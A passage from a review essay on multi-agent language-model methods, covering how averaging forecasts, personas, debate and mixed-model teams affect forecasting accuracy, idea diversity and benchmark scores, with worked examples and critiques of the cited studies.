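Because the reports were all the same short length, a panel that finds more flaws has to leave most of them out. It must choose the few that an author would act on, and debating whether each flaw is real may not help with that choice. The result also concerns finished papers, from which referees and authors may already have removed the obvious errors. Havranek and Irsova tested two particular tools with 44 authors in one area of economics, which can't settle the question for drafts, other fields or other tools. They had built both tools themselves, though, so they are unlikely to have been biased against them.

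They also checked whether an AI judge would have reached the authors' verdict. Gemini, whose model family had written none of the reports, would have put paper-workshop first. In a separate exercise, three AI judges almost always ranked the real journal referee's report last. Authors who remembered that report usually placed it first, and none placed it last. Much of the evidence for panels of experts comes from models grading text, including ChatGPT's preference for the longer answers written by Do and colleagues' three experts. Here, the model and the people who had to use the text disagreed about which was best.

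## Forecasting by averaging differently framed agents

A forecaster gives a probability, such as a 70% chance that a parliament will pass a bill, rather than accepting or rejecting an answer as a proof checker does. If several agents vote on whether the bill will pass, forecasts of 55% and 95% both count as the same yes vote. Adding voters also makes the result more decisive, whether it is right or wrong, as Condorcet's theorem describes. Averaging the forecasts takes each agent's uncertainty into account, and the result always lies between the lowest and highest forecasts.

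### What averaging guarantees

Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, explain the benefit of averaging with an identity that Krogh and Vedelsby published in 1994. Let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. For forecasts pᵢ with an average of p̄,

(p̄ − y)² = average of (pᵢ − y)² − average of (pᵢ − p̄)²

The squared error of the average forecast equals the agents' average squared error minus the variance of their forecasts. Suppose three agents give an event probabilities of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and it happens. Their squared errors are 0.36, 0.16 and 0.04, which average 0.187. The average forecast is 0.6, with a squared error of 0.160. The difference, 0.027, is the variance of the three forecasts.

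The agent that forecast 0.8 did much better than the group. The identity guarantees only that the average forecast does at least as well as its members do on average, and the best member may do much better than the average forecast.

A wider spread doesn't help by itself either. If the outer two agents had forecast 0.2 and 1.0, the spread would have risen to 0.107, but the members' average error would have risen by the same amount, and the group's error would still be 0.160. Personas that push some agents up and others down equally don't change the group's forecast. They help only if they move the average closer to the truth. Repeating one prompt can't do that reliably, because it only removes the random scatter around the model's typical forecast.

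### The Brier score

The usual measure of accuracy is the *Brier score*, the average of (p − y)² over all questions, where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. On a benchmark of real-world questions, *Foresight Arena* (2026) lists 0.121 for the general public and 0.096 for superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records.

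Scores on different sets of questions aren't comparable, because rare events are easy to score well on. If a share b of the events happen, a forecaster who says b every time scores b(1 − b), which is 0.25 when half of them happen and 0.0196 when 2% do. A constant forecast that differs from b by d adds d² to that score. A forecaster who can't beat the best constant forecast hasn't shown an ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones.

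### Crowds of models and repeated runs

In *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024) pooled the forecasts of twelve language models on questions from a real tournament and found no statistically significant difference in accuracy from a crowd of 925 people. But the test had only 31 questions, so it could easily have missed a real difference. It also varied the models, so it did not test the effect of varying the prompts.

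Later pools of models show how much the gain depends on disagreement. *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) had seven models forecast 104 football matches. Their equal-weight average improved on the average model's Brier score by only 0.0047, because the models mostly agreed, and it wasn't significantly better than any single model. Aitchison and colleagues found that five forecasts per question worked best when spread over four models. But they had only three forecasts from each model, so they couldn't test taking all five from one.

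Repeated runs of one system are the baseline in forecasting, as self-consistency is for questions with fixed answers. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) tested several ways to combine repeated forecasts and concluded that minor variations couldn't meaningfully improve on the simple average.

When agents search the web, plain runs can differ in what they find as well as in their sampling. FutureSearch's *Run agents twice for fun and profit* describes two runs of Claude Opus 4.6 on whether Brazil's lower house would pass a long-stalled green bill. The first searched for the bill's number and status, and forecast 30%. The second happened to find that Brazil was about to host the COP30 climate summit, which gave politicians a reason to act, and forecast 35%. The bill passed. Over 1,367 questions, the two runs scored 0.130 each, and averaging them with one Gemini run and one GPT run brought the score to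 0.125. That average combines repeated runs with different models, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

### Personas and roles on one model

No forecasting study seems to show personas clearly beating an equal number of plain samples from the same model. Iadisernia and Camassa (2025), in *Prompting for Policy*, came closest to testing this and found no measurable difference. They had GPT-4o fill in 50 quarterly rounds of the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters, which covers inflation, growth and unemployment. Each round had forecasts from 2,368 personas and from 100 runs with no persona. The errors of the two groups' median forecasts differed by 0.01 percentage points on average (p = 0.31), even though the persona group had many more forecasts.

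Averaging so many personas achieved little because their forecasts barely differed. Their forecasts for the next year's inflation typically had a standard deviation of 0.04 percentage points, compared with 0.24 for the human panel. The averaging identity implies that averaging reduces the squared error by the square of the standard deviation, here about 0.0016. The panel's average error was 0.95 points, or about 0.9 when squared, so averaging could remove only about 0.2% of the squared error. The same rough calculation gives 6% for the human panel.

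The choice of personas may explain some of this agreement. Iadisernia and Camassa started from about 370 million persona descriptions and kept only neutral experts on euro-area monetary policy, which excluded optimists and sceptics. Every agent also read the same central bank statement and economic data. The result is therefore strong evidence against pooling similar experts, but weaker evidence against giving agents opposing views.

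In *Simulating the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, Hansen, Horton and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o mini to simulate the American version of the survey, with personas based on the education, job and location of real participants. Leaving out these details slightly increased errors. Leaving out recent economic data increased them more, and leaving out the previous survey's median forecasts increased them the most. The personas may have improved each agent's forecast rather than made errors cancel across agents, so the small gain doesn't show that a varied pool has an advantage.

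Giving agents different jobs did no better in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026). They ran Claude Opus 4.6 on 100 questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet real money on events. They changed only how the agents were organised, keeping the model, tools and available information the same.

| Method | Brier score | Tokens per question |
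|---|---|---|
| Research, analysis and forecast in sequence | 0.153 | 55,253 |
| Three independent forecasts, pooled | 0.159 | 15,362 |
| Planner with three specialists | 0.162 | 49,215 |
| Debate of three | 0.170 | 36,015 |
| Discussion until forecasts agree | 0.181 | 15,113 |
| Market price | 0.152 | |

The specialists scored slightly worse than the independent forecasters and used three times as many tokens. None of the differences between methods was statistically significant, and Nechepurenko and Shuvalov estimate that confirming the smaller ones would take well over a thousand questions. The agents could also look up each market's recent prices, and copying the price would have matched or beaten all five methods.

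### Discussion among copies and among different models

The same experiment hints at how discussion might harm a forecast. A Brier score equals the uncertainty of the questions plus calibration error minus resolution. Calibration error is the gap between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate events that happen from events that don't. Debate and independent forecasting had the same calibration error (0.020), but debate had lower resolution (0.100 against 0.110). Reading one another's forecasts may have led the copies to drop useful distinctions between questions.

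Forced agreement had the lowest resolution, 0.094. Oddly, its agents used no more tokens than the independent forecasters, so they can't have discussed most questions for long. Chance may explain part of their poor score.

Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, varied both the models and the information. Groups of three agents forecast 202 questions from a tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus. Some groups combined GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, while others used three copies of one of these models. In some groups all three agents received the same background facts, and in others each agent received different facts. Each agent first forecast alone, then read the group's forecasts and reasoning and forecast again.

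The table gives the *log loss* of each group's median forecast. Log loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual outcome, so lower is better. If an event happens, a forecast of 80% scores 0.22 and a forecast of 50% scores 0.69.

| Group and information | Before discussion | After | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different models, shared facts | 0.501 | 0.481 | 0.017 |
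| Different models, split facts | 0.475 | 0.453 | 0.18 |
| Same model, shared facts | 0.525 | 0.545 | 0.14 |
| Same model, split facts | 0.517 | 0.525 | 0.72 |

Discussion helped mixed groups by about 4% but didn't help copies. The copies also had a second chance to think, so the gain in mixed groups probably came from reading other models' forecasts. With four comparisons, though, a p-value of 0.017 is only borderline. Mixed groups were also ahead before discussion, by 0.024 with shared facts and 0.042 with split facts, so choosing different models seems to have mattered at least as much as discussion.

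The experiment can't show whether discussion pools information. The background facts didn't significantly improve the agents' first forecasts, so sharing them could add little. Schneider and Schramm suspect that summarising the facts lost something useful.

*The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas, 2026) found a similar benefit from discussion among different models. Small models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google forecast 44 events at the 2026 football World Cup. Groups with one model from each company exchanged short messages until they agreed on a team and a probability. The average of four group forecasts was more accurate than the average of twelve independent forecasts on 31 of the 44 events (p = 0.0016).

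Greater confidence alone could have produced some of this gain. The researchers scored every forecast by the probability it gave the betting market's favourite, and favourites won 35 of the 44 events. If the independent forecasts were too cautious, any discussion that raised confidence in favourites would have improved the score. Unlike an average, a negotiated forecast can be more confident than every individual forecast behind it.

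Like the agent that said 0.8 in the earlier example, Google's model forecasting alone was still significantly more accurate than the discussion groups. Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues point out that nobody could have known beforehand which model would be best. They tested groups of copies of the same model on two other tasks, estimating the number of disks in a jar and judging research papers, and discussion didn't help on either. They didn't test copies on the football forecasts.

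### Five lenses against five clones

*I Ran Five Diverse AI Agents Against Five Clones for 14 Nights* (Jozefiak, 2026) reports one of the few direct contests between varied and identical agents. Jozefiak builds multi-agent systems and publishes the results in a newsletter. All ten agents ran on Claude Opus 5 with the same budget and tools. Each morning they read 30 new posts from Hacker News, Reddit and X, and estimated the probability that each would pass a set level of popularity within 48 hours. A script checked the outcomes.

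The clones shared a prompt with a general theory of why posts spread. Three of the diverse agents specialised in one site each. A fourth looked at whether a topic had been popular over the past month, and a fifth judged only the post itself, with no knowledge of recent events. These differences changed what the agents knew as well as how they approached the task, so even a clear win for the diverse agents wouldn't have isolated the effect of framing.

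Before the trial, Jozefiak fixed the scoring rule and the possible conclusions, and required the diverse agents' forecasts to be less correlated than the clones'. This check was useful on the first night, when the diverse agents gave very different reasons but nearly the same forecasts, within 0.05 of one another on 26 of the 30 posts. Their average correlation was 0.909, compared with 0.959 for the clones. Jozefiak called this "one opinion with five accents", but reports that the lenses did lead to different thinking over the whole trial.

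After 14 nights and 4,130 scored forecasts, the diverse team led with a Brier score of 0.0225 to the clones' 0.0275, and had won nine nights. If the teams were equally good, the diverse team would win at least nine nights about 21% of the time. Jozefiak then found that a made-up base rate in the experiment was wrong by a factor of 15. A constant forecast tied both teams, so neither had shown any skill.

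Both scores look excellent only because few posts become popular. If 2.5% of them do, forecasting 2.5% for every post scores 0.024, which is between the two teams' scores. Raising that constant forecast by seven percentage points would worsen the score by about 0.005, the same as the gap between the teams. One team could therefore lead because its forecasts were closer to the overall rate, even if it was no better at telling which posts would become popular.

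The trial was smaller than the number of forecasts suggests. Ten agents forecast each post, so the 4,130 forecasts cover about 413 posts, and at a rate of 2.5% only about ten of those would have become popular. A constant forecast is trivial to compute, and including one as a third baseline from the start would have kept the diverse team's lead from being mistaken for a success.

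## Whether personas and discussion widen the range of ideas

Pooling forecasts, proofs or exam answers aims at one good output, because each is either right or wrong. But someone who asks for ten research ideas or story plots wants ten good options that differ. If eight of ten agents propose the same plot, that would count as strong agreement in a vote, but the user gets at most three different plots. Tests of idea generation therefore score the variety of the set as well as the quality of each idea.

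### Counting different ideas

*Semantic diversity* is the degree to which a set of texts differ in meaning. To estimate it, software turns each text into a vector with an embedding model and compares the vectors' directions, much as Ferreira and colleagues did with personas. A common measure is the *Vendi score*, which estimates how many fully distinct texts a set amounts to. The calculation puts the similarities between n texts into a table, divides every entry by n, and finds the table's eigenvalues λ, which add up to 1:

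Vendi score = exp(−Σ λ ln λ)

For two texts with similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. Their score is 1 if they are identical, 1.38 if s = 0.8, 1.75 if s = 0.5, and 2 if they have nothing in common. A simpler measure is the average difference between pairs of texts.

Both measures match human judgement fairly well. In *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026) had three people sort sets of 20 answers, grouping together answers that expressed the same idea. Across ten sets, each measure had a rank correlation of 0.92 with the number of groups.

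Neither measure assesses whether a text is good or even answers the question. The scores also depend on the embedding model and the number of texts, so they are not comparable across studies. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) scored the same outputs at 3.04 with one embedding model and 1.86 with another, although the ranking of methods hardly changed.

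### Debate makes separate sessions more alike

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues had five copies of a small model debate for two rounds, then had the same model pick the best final text. The tasks were proposing scientific ideas based on a keyword, writing persuasive essays, solving practical puzzles with household objects, and general creative writing. They ran each session 15 times and measured how much the chosen texts differed within groups of five. Their score therefore measures the variety a user would get by running the whole system repeatedly.

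| Average over four tasks | Qwen3-8B quality | Qwen3-8B variety | Gemma-3-12B quality | Gemma-3-12B variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One draft | 69.8 | 1.96 | 78.1 | 2.18 |
| One draft, revised alone | 72.3 | 1.99 | 81.2 | 2.18 |
| Best of five independent drafts | 71.2 | 1.96 | 79.3 | 2.16 |
| Debate | 77.8 | 1.91 | 83.2 | 2.08 |
| Debate with professional personas | 78.1 | 2.01 | 83.0 | 2.20 |
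| Modified debate | 77.8 | 2.41 | 82.9 | 2.56 |

Debate reduced variety compared with independent drafts, by only about 3% for Qwen and 4% for Gemma, but by 9% for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Longer debates reduced variety further. On scientific ideas, going from one round to five lowered Qwen's variety from 2.54 to 2.38 but raised its quality score from 69.9 to 78.0. Personas such as an economist and a historian roughly offset the loss of variety.

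Debate reduced variety even when the agents came from five model families. On scientific ideas, variety fell from 3.41 with independent drafts to 3.29 after debate, and on the puzzles it fell from 2.89 to 2.63. Both mixed teams were still far more varied than Qwen alone.

The gain in quality is harder to interpret because debate took 16 calls and the independent drafts took about six. The debate prompt also told agents to filter out clichés and write something "highly original", and the judge, a larger Qwen model, was likely to reward writing of that kind. A fairer control would let independent agents revise their drafts under the same instruction, with the same number of calls.

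In the modified debate, each agent keeps one "cognitive lens" (analytical, emotional, critical, analogical or practical) throughout and reads only the two drafts least like its own. Variety was 26% higher than in plain debate for Qwen and 23% higher for Gemma, with little change in average quality. Giving agents lenses and fewer drafts to read seems to matter more than which drafts they read. On scientific ideas, plain debate scored 2.47 for variety, while agents with lenses scored 2.88 when they read two random drafts and 3.04 when they read the two least similar to their own.

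Some of the added variety came from answers that missed the point. One modified debate was given the problem of carrying an antique lamp with a backpack, socks, a T-shirt and bubble wrap, and it produced a reflection on containers without explaining how to carry the lamp. An embedding model would count that answer as a distinct idea. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the modified debate lower than plain debate on a sample of the puzzles (30.9 against 35.2) but higher on essays (79.1 against 70.3).

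Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues also argue that results can differ between sessions only if agents stay different within each session. Their proof skips a step, because convergence within sessions reduces variety between them only if the sessions converge on similar ideas. If all five agents in each session copied one randomly chosen first draft, they would end up with identical texts, but the final texts would still vary between sessions exactly as much as single drafts do. Copies of one model may well converge on similar ideas across sessions, because they usually share the same tendencies.

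### Leaders, students and blind first drafts

In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) varied which agents took part in a discussion and what they could read. In each session, three agents running on DeepSeek-V3 discussed an AI research topic and then produced a proposal. The researchers ran 50 sessions on each of 20 topics, and DeepSeek-V3 scored a sample of the proposals out of 10.

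| Group | Variety, all topics together | Overall quality | Novelty | Workability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-year PhD students | 8.08 | 7.88 | 6.48 | 7.95 |
| Leader with two collaborators | 6.93 | 8.03 | 7.08 | 6.43 |
| Mixed seniority | 6.08 | 8.32 | 7.92 | 6.43 |
| No assigned roles | 5.57 | 7.95 | 6.75 | 7.03 |
| Experts from different fields | 4.65 | 8.50 | 8.02 | 6.42 |

The student personas produced the most varied proposals and the expert personas the least. The experts' proposals scored higher for quality and novelty, while the students' were more workable. Chen and colleagues conclude that authority narrows the range of ideas.

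The ranking depends on the measure of variety, however. The scores in the table include differences between topics, so a group loses points if its robotics proposals resemble its neuroscience proposals. Someone who wants many ideas on one topic needs variety within that topic. By that measure, groups without assigned roles scored 3.09, students 2.76, leader-led groups 2.29 and experts 2.20. Even this ranking is uncertain, because another table in the paper implies a score of 1.66 for the groups without assigned roles.

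Seniority alone doesn't seem to narrow the range of ideas. When all three agents talked as equals, senior researchers' proposals were slightly more varied than junior researchers' (3.02 against 2.89). Groups with a leader scored lower for variety. In further runs at temperatures of 0.3 and 1.0, three senior researchers without a leader scored 3.39 and 3.45, while a senior leader with two junior collaborators scored 2.79 at both temperatures. The collaborators' junior status probably explains little of that gap, because junior researchers talking as equals had scored nearly as high as senior ones.

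The transcripts suggest how this happens. In one neuroscience session, the leader assigned brain imaging to one collaborator and its limitations and ethics to the other. Neither proposed another direction, and the final title recombined the leader's themes. Collaborators opened with a disagreement in fewer than 1% of leader-led sessions. They also wrote about 340 words per session, compared with 1,200 for the students, so leader-led groups had less discussion to draw on.

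Chen and colleagues attribute the experts' low score to hierarchy too, but the task they gave the experts may have contributed. Multi-scale models, synaptic plasticity and clinical uses recur in the experts' neuroscience titles. The instruction to combine fields may have led every session to develop ideas in the same way.

Chen and colleagues also tried a blind first round, as in the nominal group technique, in which agents write before they read one another's ideas. They recommend it because it made early contributions more varied. But the final proposals were less varied than when agents could read the whole conversation from the start, scoring 2.67 against 3.13 for senior researchers. With GPT-5.1 the scores were 2.53 and 2.82, both well above the standard discussion format's 1.66. For students the two methods scored about the same. A blind start does little to widen the final range of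 ideas if each session then merges its drafts into one proposal.

The researchers also kept the personas but ran the three agents on DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. Variety within topics rose by 34% for the experts and by 15% for the leader-led groups, though the 15% rise was not statistically significant. These tests covered only five topics, while the single-model scores came from all 20. For students, variety fell by 4% on the five topics but rose from 2.76 to 3.40 in a larger test on all 20. The larger test contradicts the paper's claim that student groups have nothing to gain from mixing models.

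### Personas without conversation

Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues tested personas more cleanly, because their AI agents never read one another's work. Participants were asked to propose a scientific hypothesis, such as why stars might be vanishing from the sky, or to write a story of three to five sentences. They worked alone or shared the work with an AI in one of several ways. In the plain version, the AI was always the same Qwen3 model. In the varied version, it was one of five models with a randomly drawn persona, such as a crime-novel enthusiast in Washington.

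The table separates the effect of personas on Qwen from the further effect of adding the other four models. Each figure is the change in diversity as a percentage of the diversity of people working alone.

| Division of work | Personas, hypotheses | Mixing models, hypotheses | Personas, stories | Mixing models, stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI does everything | +23.8 | +20.0 | +31.1 | +15.1 |
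| Person drafts, AI finishes | +1.8 | +12.0 | +7.2 | +11.2 |
| Person supplies ideas, AI writes | +5.5 | +7.7 | +7.2 | +11.2 |
| AI drafts, person finishes | +7.6 | −3.2 | +8.8 | +4.8 |
| AI supplies ideas, person writes | +0.4 | −2.4 | +0.6 | +7.0 |

Personas and model mixing both raised diversity in the three modes where the AI wrote the final text, and had the largest effect when no person took part. When a person finished the text, personas raised diversity modestly if the AI had written a draft and hardly at all if it had only supplied ideas. In those cases, mixing models slightly reduced the diversity of hypotheses but increased the diversity of stories. Two of the story rows are identical, which may be a copying error.

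The first row compares equal numbers of persona runs and plain runs of the same model. The persona runs did clearly better, with large gains on both tasks, but the samples were small because Qwen wrote only some of the answers in the varied version.

A simple calculation shows why personas can help here even though they do little for a vote. If a set draws equally on m personas, two answers chosen at random come from the same persona with probability 1/m. Let w be the average difference between answers from the same persona and b the average difference between answers from different ones. The diversity of the set is then

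w/m + (1 − 1/m)b

With invented values of w = 0.2 within each persona and b = 0.5 between personas, five personas give a diversity of 0.44, more than twice that of one persona alone. The pool can therefore be diverse even if each persona is repetitive, as long as the personas differ from one another. In a vote, these differences help only if they move votes towards the right answer. Persona collapse would lower b, but a crime-novel enthusiast can still start a story differently than a nurse would.

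In the sorting exercise, twenty hypotheses from people contained 7.5 different ideas on average, while twenty from GPT-5.4 with a single prompt contained 1.8. Twenty from a mixture of ten other models with personas contained 7.2. The two AI sets differed in both models and prompts, so comparing them doesn't show how much the personas contributed.

### Disagreement that discussion did not put to use

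Personas can also make agents hold different opinions, which might give them more to learn from one another. *The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) tested this on topics from citizens' assemblies, in which randomly selected members of the public discuss a policy. Five agents rated statements about the topic and ranked policies before and after a discussion. The study measured disagreement as the average distance between their survey answers, which shows the spread of their opinions rather than the range of their ideas.

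Initial disagreement was about 7.5 in agent groups without personas, compared with about 18.8 in human assemblies. Flechtner then sorted real participants' answers into five clusters per topic and gave each agent a persona based on one cluster. Initial disagreement rose to 27.7.

The test of reasoning was whether agents who agreed about the considerations also agreed, to a similar degree, about what to do. For each pair of agents, ρ_C is the correlation between their ratings of the statements and ρ_P the correlation between their policy rankings:

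Index = 1 − 2 × average of |ρ_C − ρ_P|

A pair of agents with correlations of 0.8 on considerations and 0.7 on policies scores 0.8. A pair with correlations of 0.8 and −0.2 scores −1, because the two agents agree on the considerations but rank the policies in nearly unrelated ways. Discussion raised this index by an average of 0.099 in human assemblies. In the persona groups it fell by 0.058, a change that was not statistically significant. The agents moved closer together on the considerations but not on the policies, whereas people moved closer on both.

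Agents that kept their policy rankings may have done so because the persona prompt told them to "adopt this viewpoint consistently" in the discussion and in both surveys. The personas also came from the five most distinctive views in each cluster, which probably exaggerated the disagreement. The pilot had 60 discussions on three topics with two models. It shows that assigning agents opposing views doesn't ensure useful discussion, but it is weak evidence that models can't learn from disagreement.

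### Drafting apart, then revising

For a user who wants a range of options, these results support giving agents different prompts, having them write without seeing each other's drafts, and keeping the drafts separate. Discussion is more useful once the user has chosen an option and wants to improve it, because losing the alternatives no longer matters.

In the experiments of Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, agents produced lower-quality work without discussion. The best of five independent drafts scored 6.6 points below debate with Qwen and about four points below it with Gemma. An agent that revised a single draft alone achieved about 30% of debate's gain over an unrevised draft with Qwen and 60% with Gemma, with no loss of variety.

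The modified debate may owe its variety to the five cognitive lenses. They made the agents' drafts differ before the first exchange, and discussion then tended to make the drafts more alike. Without the debate, the drafts might have varied more. The obvious next test is to give agents the same lenses, have each write and revise alone, and compare the results with those of the modified debate, at 16 calls each.

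## Teams of different models

A persona or strategy prompt leaves the underlying model unchanged, so it usually doesn't correct facts the model has learned wrongly. Models from different developers are trained differently, so one may know a fact that another has learned wrongly. In the study of rough numerical estimates described earlier, the correlation between errors was 0.591 for answers from different models and 0.906 for answers from the same model. By the formula for effective votes, five answers from one model count as 1.08 independent voters, while one answer from each of five models gives 1.49. The gain is small, but larger than the persona studies found.

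### The case for mixing

An early system, *ReConcile* (2023), put ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude 2 in a discussion. The models exchanged arguments meant to persuade one another and rated their confidence, and the final vote weighted answers by confidence. On seven benchmarks of common-sense, mathematical and logical reasoning, it beat self-consistency, self-revision and two earlier forms of debate, all running on the same models. Using different models contributed more to the gain than any other part of the design.

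*Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the layered method that Wunderlich and colleagues later tested with copies of one model. The original version used different models as the agents. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a GPT-4 judge compares a system's responses to everyday requests with GPT-4's own, a team of downloadable models scored 65.1%, while GPT-4o, then one of the best commercial models, scored 57.5%.

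Even critics of debate have recommended mixing models. Zhang, Cui and colleagues found no consistent advantage for debate over single-agent methods, but their debates improved significantly when the agents ran on different models. They had a stake in this result because they also proposed a mixed-model debate method. The result shows only that mixed debates do better than unmixed ones, not that they beat the best model in the team.

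### Four baselines for a mixed team

A team of copies has only one model to compare with, but a mixed team has several, and the choice of baseline can decide the result. Four comparisons answer different questions:

- *The team's average member* shows whether pooling protects a user who doesn't know which model to trust.
- *The team's best member*, identified on separate questions, shows whether the team is worth running for someone who does know.
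- *Repeated samples of the best member*, as many as the team produces, separate the benefit of different models from the benefit of extra answers.
- *A plain vote of the same team* shows whether discussion or merging adds anything. In the 80 mixed debate teams described earlier, debate did about a point worse than a vote.

Few studies report all four. The third is closest to the control that every study of this subject needs, and papers on mixed-model teams often leave it out.

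### Six answers from the best model

Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) ran that control in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*. They merged one answer from each of the six models that Wang and colleagues had used, then merged six answers from WizardLM-2-8x22B, the strongest of those models. The same model did the merging both times, so only the source of the answers differed.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2.0 score |
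|---|---|
| Average of the six models alone | 37.3% |
| Best model alone | 53.1% |
| One answer from each model, merged | 59.1% |
| Six answers from the best model, merged | 65.7% |

The mixed team beat its best member by six points, but repeating the best member gained more than twice as much. Wang and colleagues had found a different result in a similar comparison. Li, Lin and colleagues suspect that the earlier test repeated a weaker model.

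The strengths of general-purpose models may overlap too much for combining them to help, so Li, Lin and colleagues also tried three small specialist models: one for general knowledge, one for mathematics and one for code. For each test, they compared 13 different mixes of six answers from these models with six answers from the specialist in that subject. One of the tests, CRUX, measures how well a model predicts what short Python functions do.

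| | MMLU | CRUX | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right specialist alone | 66.2% | 49.5% | 69.6% |
| Best of the 13 mixes | 68.9% | 47.0% | 67.6% |
| Six answers from the specialist, merged | 69.0% | 50.8% | 68.4% |

Even the best mix scored lower on code and mathematics than the specialist in each subject did alone. The general-knowledge model did all the merging, which probably explains why the mathematics specialist also scored a point lower when its own six answers were merged.

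A user has to know the subject of a question to pick the right specialist. When the questions came from all three tests without labels, the natural control was the code model, the best all-rounder. Six of its answers combined scored 59.7%. The best two of the 13 mixes scored 59.9% and 60.0%, which are tiny leads for the best of 13 tries.

Variety still helped when accuracy stayed the same. Across about 70 combinations of models and temperatures per test, Li, Lin and colleagues estimated the separate effects of the answers' average accuracy and their variety (measured by the Vendi score). An increase of one standard deviation in accuracy went with a gain of 2.6 to 4.7 points, and the same increase in variety went with a gain of 1.4 to 2.8. However, adding a different model usually changed both accuracy and variety.

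In one small experiment, researchers merged 30 answers from Qwen2-7B on MMLU, then added answers from a second model. Adding Llama-3.1-8B, which is about as accurate as Qwen2-7B on that test, raised the score by around two points. Adding a code model, which is about five points less accurate, lowered it by more than one and a half points. Mixing models carries less of this risk in creative work, where it widened the range of ideas, because a user can ignore a weak model's suggestions.

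### Fifteen models on Colombian law

Larger teams run into the same problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 four-option questions. The models had no web access and ranged from Gemini 3.1 Pro to much weaker ones such as Command R.

| | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Average of the 15 models | 74.6% |
| Vote of all 15 | 84.3% |
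| Best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% |
| At least one model right | 98.4% |

A user who took the majority vote instead of picking one of the 15 models at random would gain nearly ten points on average. Manrique and colleagues conclude that voting doesn't help, but that is true only for a user who would otherwise choose one of the stronger models. The vote doesn't help someone who would otherwise use Gemini, and it also scored lower than Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.4 or GLM 5.2 alone.

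They blame shared errors for the vote's poor accuracy. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. This may overstate the agreement. If the figure is the share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option, a question that only one model missed would count as 100%. Shared errors must still have lowered the vote's accuracy a lot, because a majority of 15 independent voters with the same average accuracy would be right about 98% of the time.

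Unequal ability also played a part. The two weakest models were right on about 58% of the questions, and their votes counted as much as Gemini's. The paper doesn't report a vote of only the top four models, which would have shown how much the weaker ones lowered the team's accuracy, or results from repeated samples of Gemini, which would have provided the missing baseline.

### What an oracle score can hide

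Random guessing would produce an oracle score about as high as the models' 98.4%, which Manrique and colleagues take to mean that the models collectively know nearly every answer. With four options, a random guess is wrong with probability 0.75. Fifteen independent guesses are all wrong with probability 0.75¹⁵, or 1.3%, so the expected oracle score from guessing is 98.7%.

The models did far better than chance, and all 15 were right on 95 questions. But on 22 of the 300 questions that at least one model got right, at most three models were right. A vote would be unlikely to pick those answers, and some of the models that gave them may have guessed. The score also depends on the quality of the questions. Two of the hardest referred to a government resolution that the models couldn't see, and one had an answer option in which the words and the figure didn't match.

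An oracle score is more informative when answers are hard to guess, as with whole numbers, or easy to check, as with programs. Otherwise the gap between the oracle and the vote is weak evidence of what a better rule for combining answers could achieve.

Models from different companies may not give very different answers either. When Manrique and colleagues grouped the models by how often they gave the same answer, strong models clustered together regardless of company, and Claude Opus was closer to Gemini than to Claude Sonnet. Accuracy alone explains part of this, since two models that are each right 90% of the time must agree on at least 80% of questions. Researchers therefore need to compare the models' mistakes to tell whether they reason in similar ways.

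### Why capability has to be held constant

In the audit of diversity measures mentioned earlier, Kim found that a small mixed team rarely beats its best member. Kim formed every trio from 30 models on MMLU-Pro, 22 on TruthfulQA and 20 on MuSiQue, and counted a trio's vote as correct if at least two of its models answered correctly.

| | MMLU-Pro | TruthfulQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trios that beat their best member | 9.95% | 4.68% | 0.61% |
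| Average gain over the best member, in points | −3.7 | −2.7 | −7.1 |

In every trio, another model correctly answered at least one question that the best model missed, so every trio had room to improve on its best member. The comparison is slightly unfair to the vote, because Kim identified the best member from the same questions used to score the vote. Choosing the best member on half the questions and scoring on the other half raised the success rates to 16%, 13% and 3%.

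The arithmetic of a trio explains much of this. A vote differs from the best member's answer only when the other two overrule it. Let the best member be right with probability b and each of the others with probability p, and suppose that their errors are independent. The others correct a mistake with probability (1 − b)p² and overturn a right answer with probability b(1 − p)². The vote therefore beats the best member only if

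[p / (1 − p)]² > b / (1 − b)

If b is 90%, the right-hand side is 9, so p / (1 − p) must exceed 3 and p must exceed 75%. A 90% model is therefore more accurate alone than in a majority vote with two 70% models, even if the three models' errors are independent. In Kim's trios, the other two models overturned right answers 2.7 to 3.9 times as often as they corrected wrong ones.

Accuracy also distorts the common diversity measure described earlier, the share of questions that at least one of two models gets wrong. If the models' errors correlate at 0.4, the measure is 15% when each model is right 90% of the time and 54% when each is right 60% of the time.

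By that measure, Kim's more diverse trios gained less from voting, with rank correlations of −0.68, −0.57 and −0.43 on the three benchmarks. Weak members caused this pattern. With the accuracy of the best and average members held constant, the correlations were +0.32, +0.24 and about zero, though only the first is clearly distinguishable from zero.

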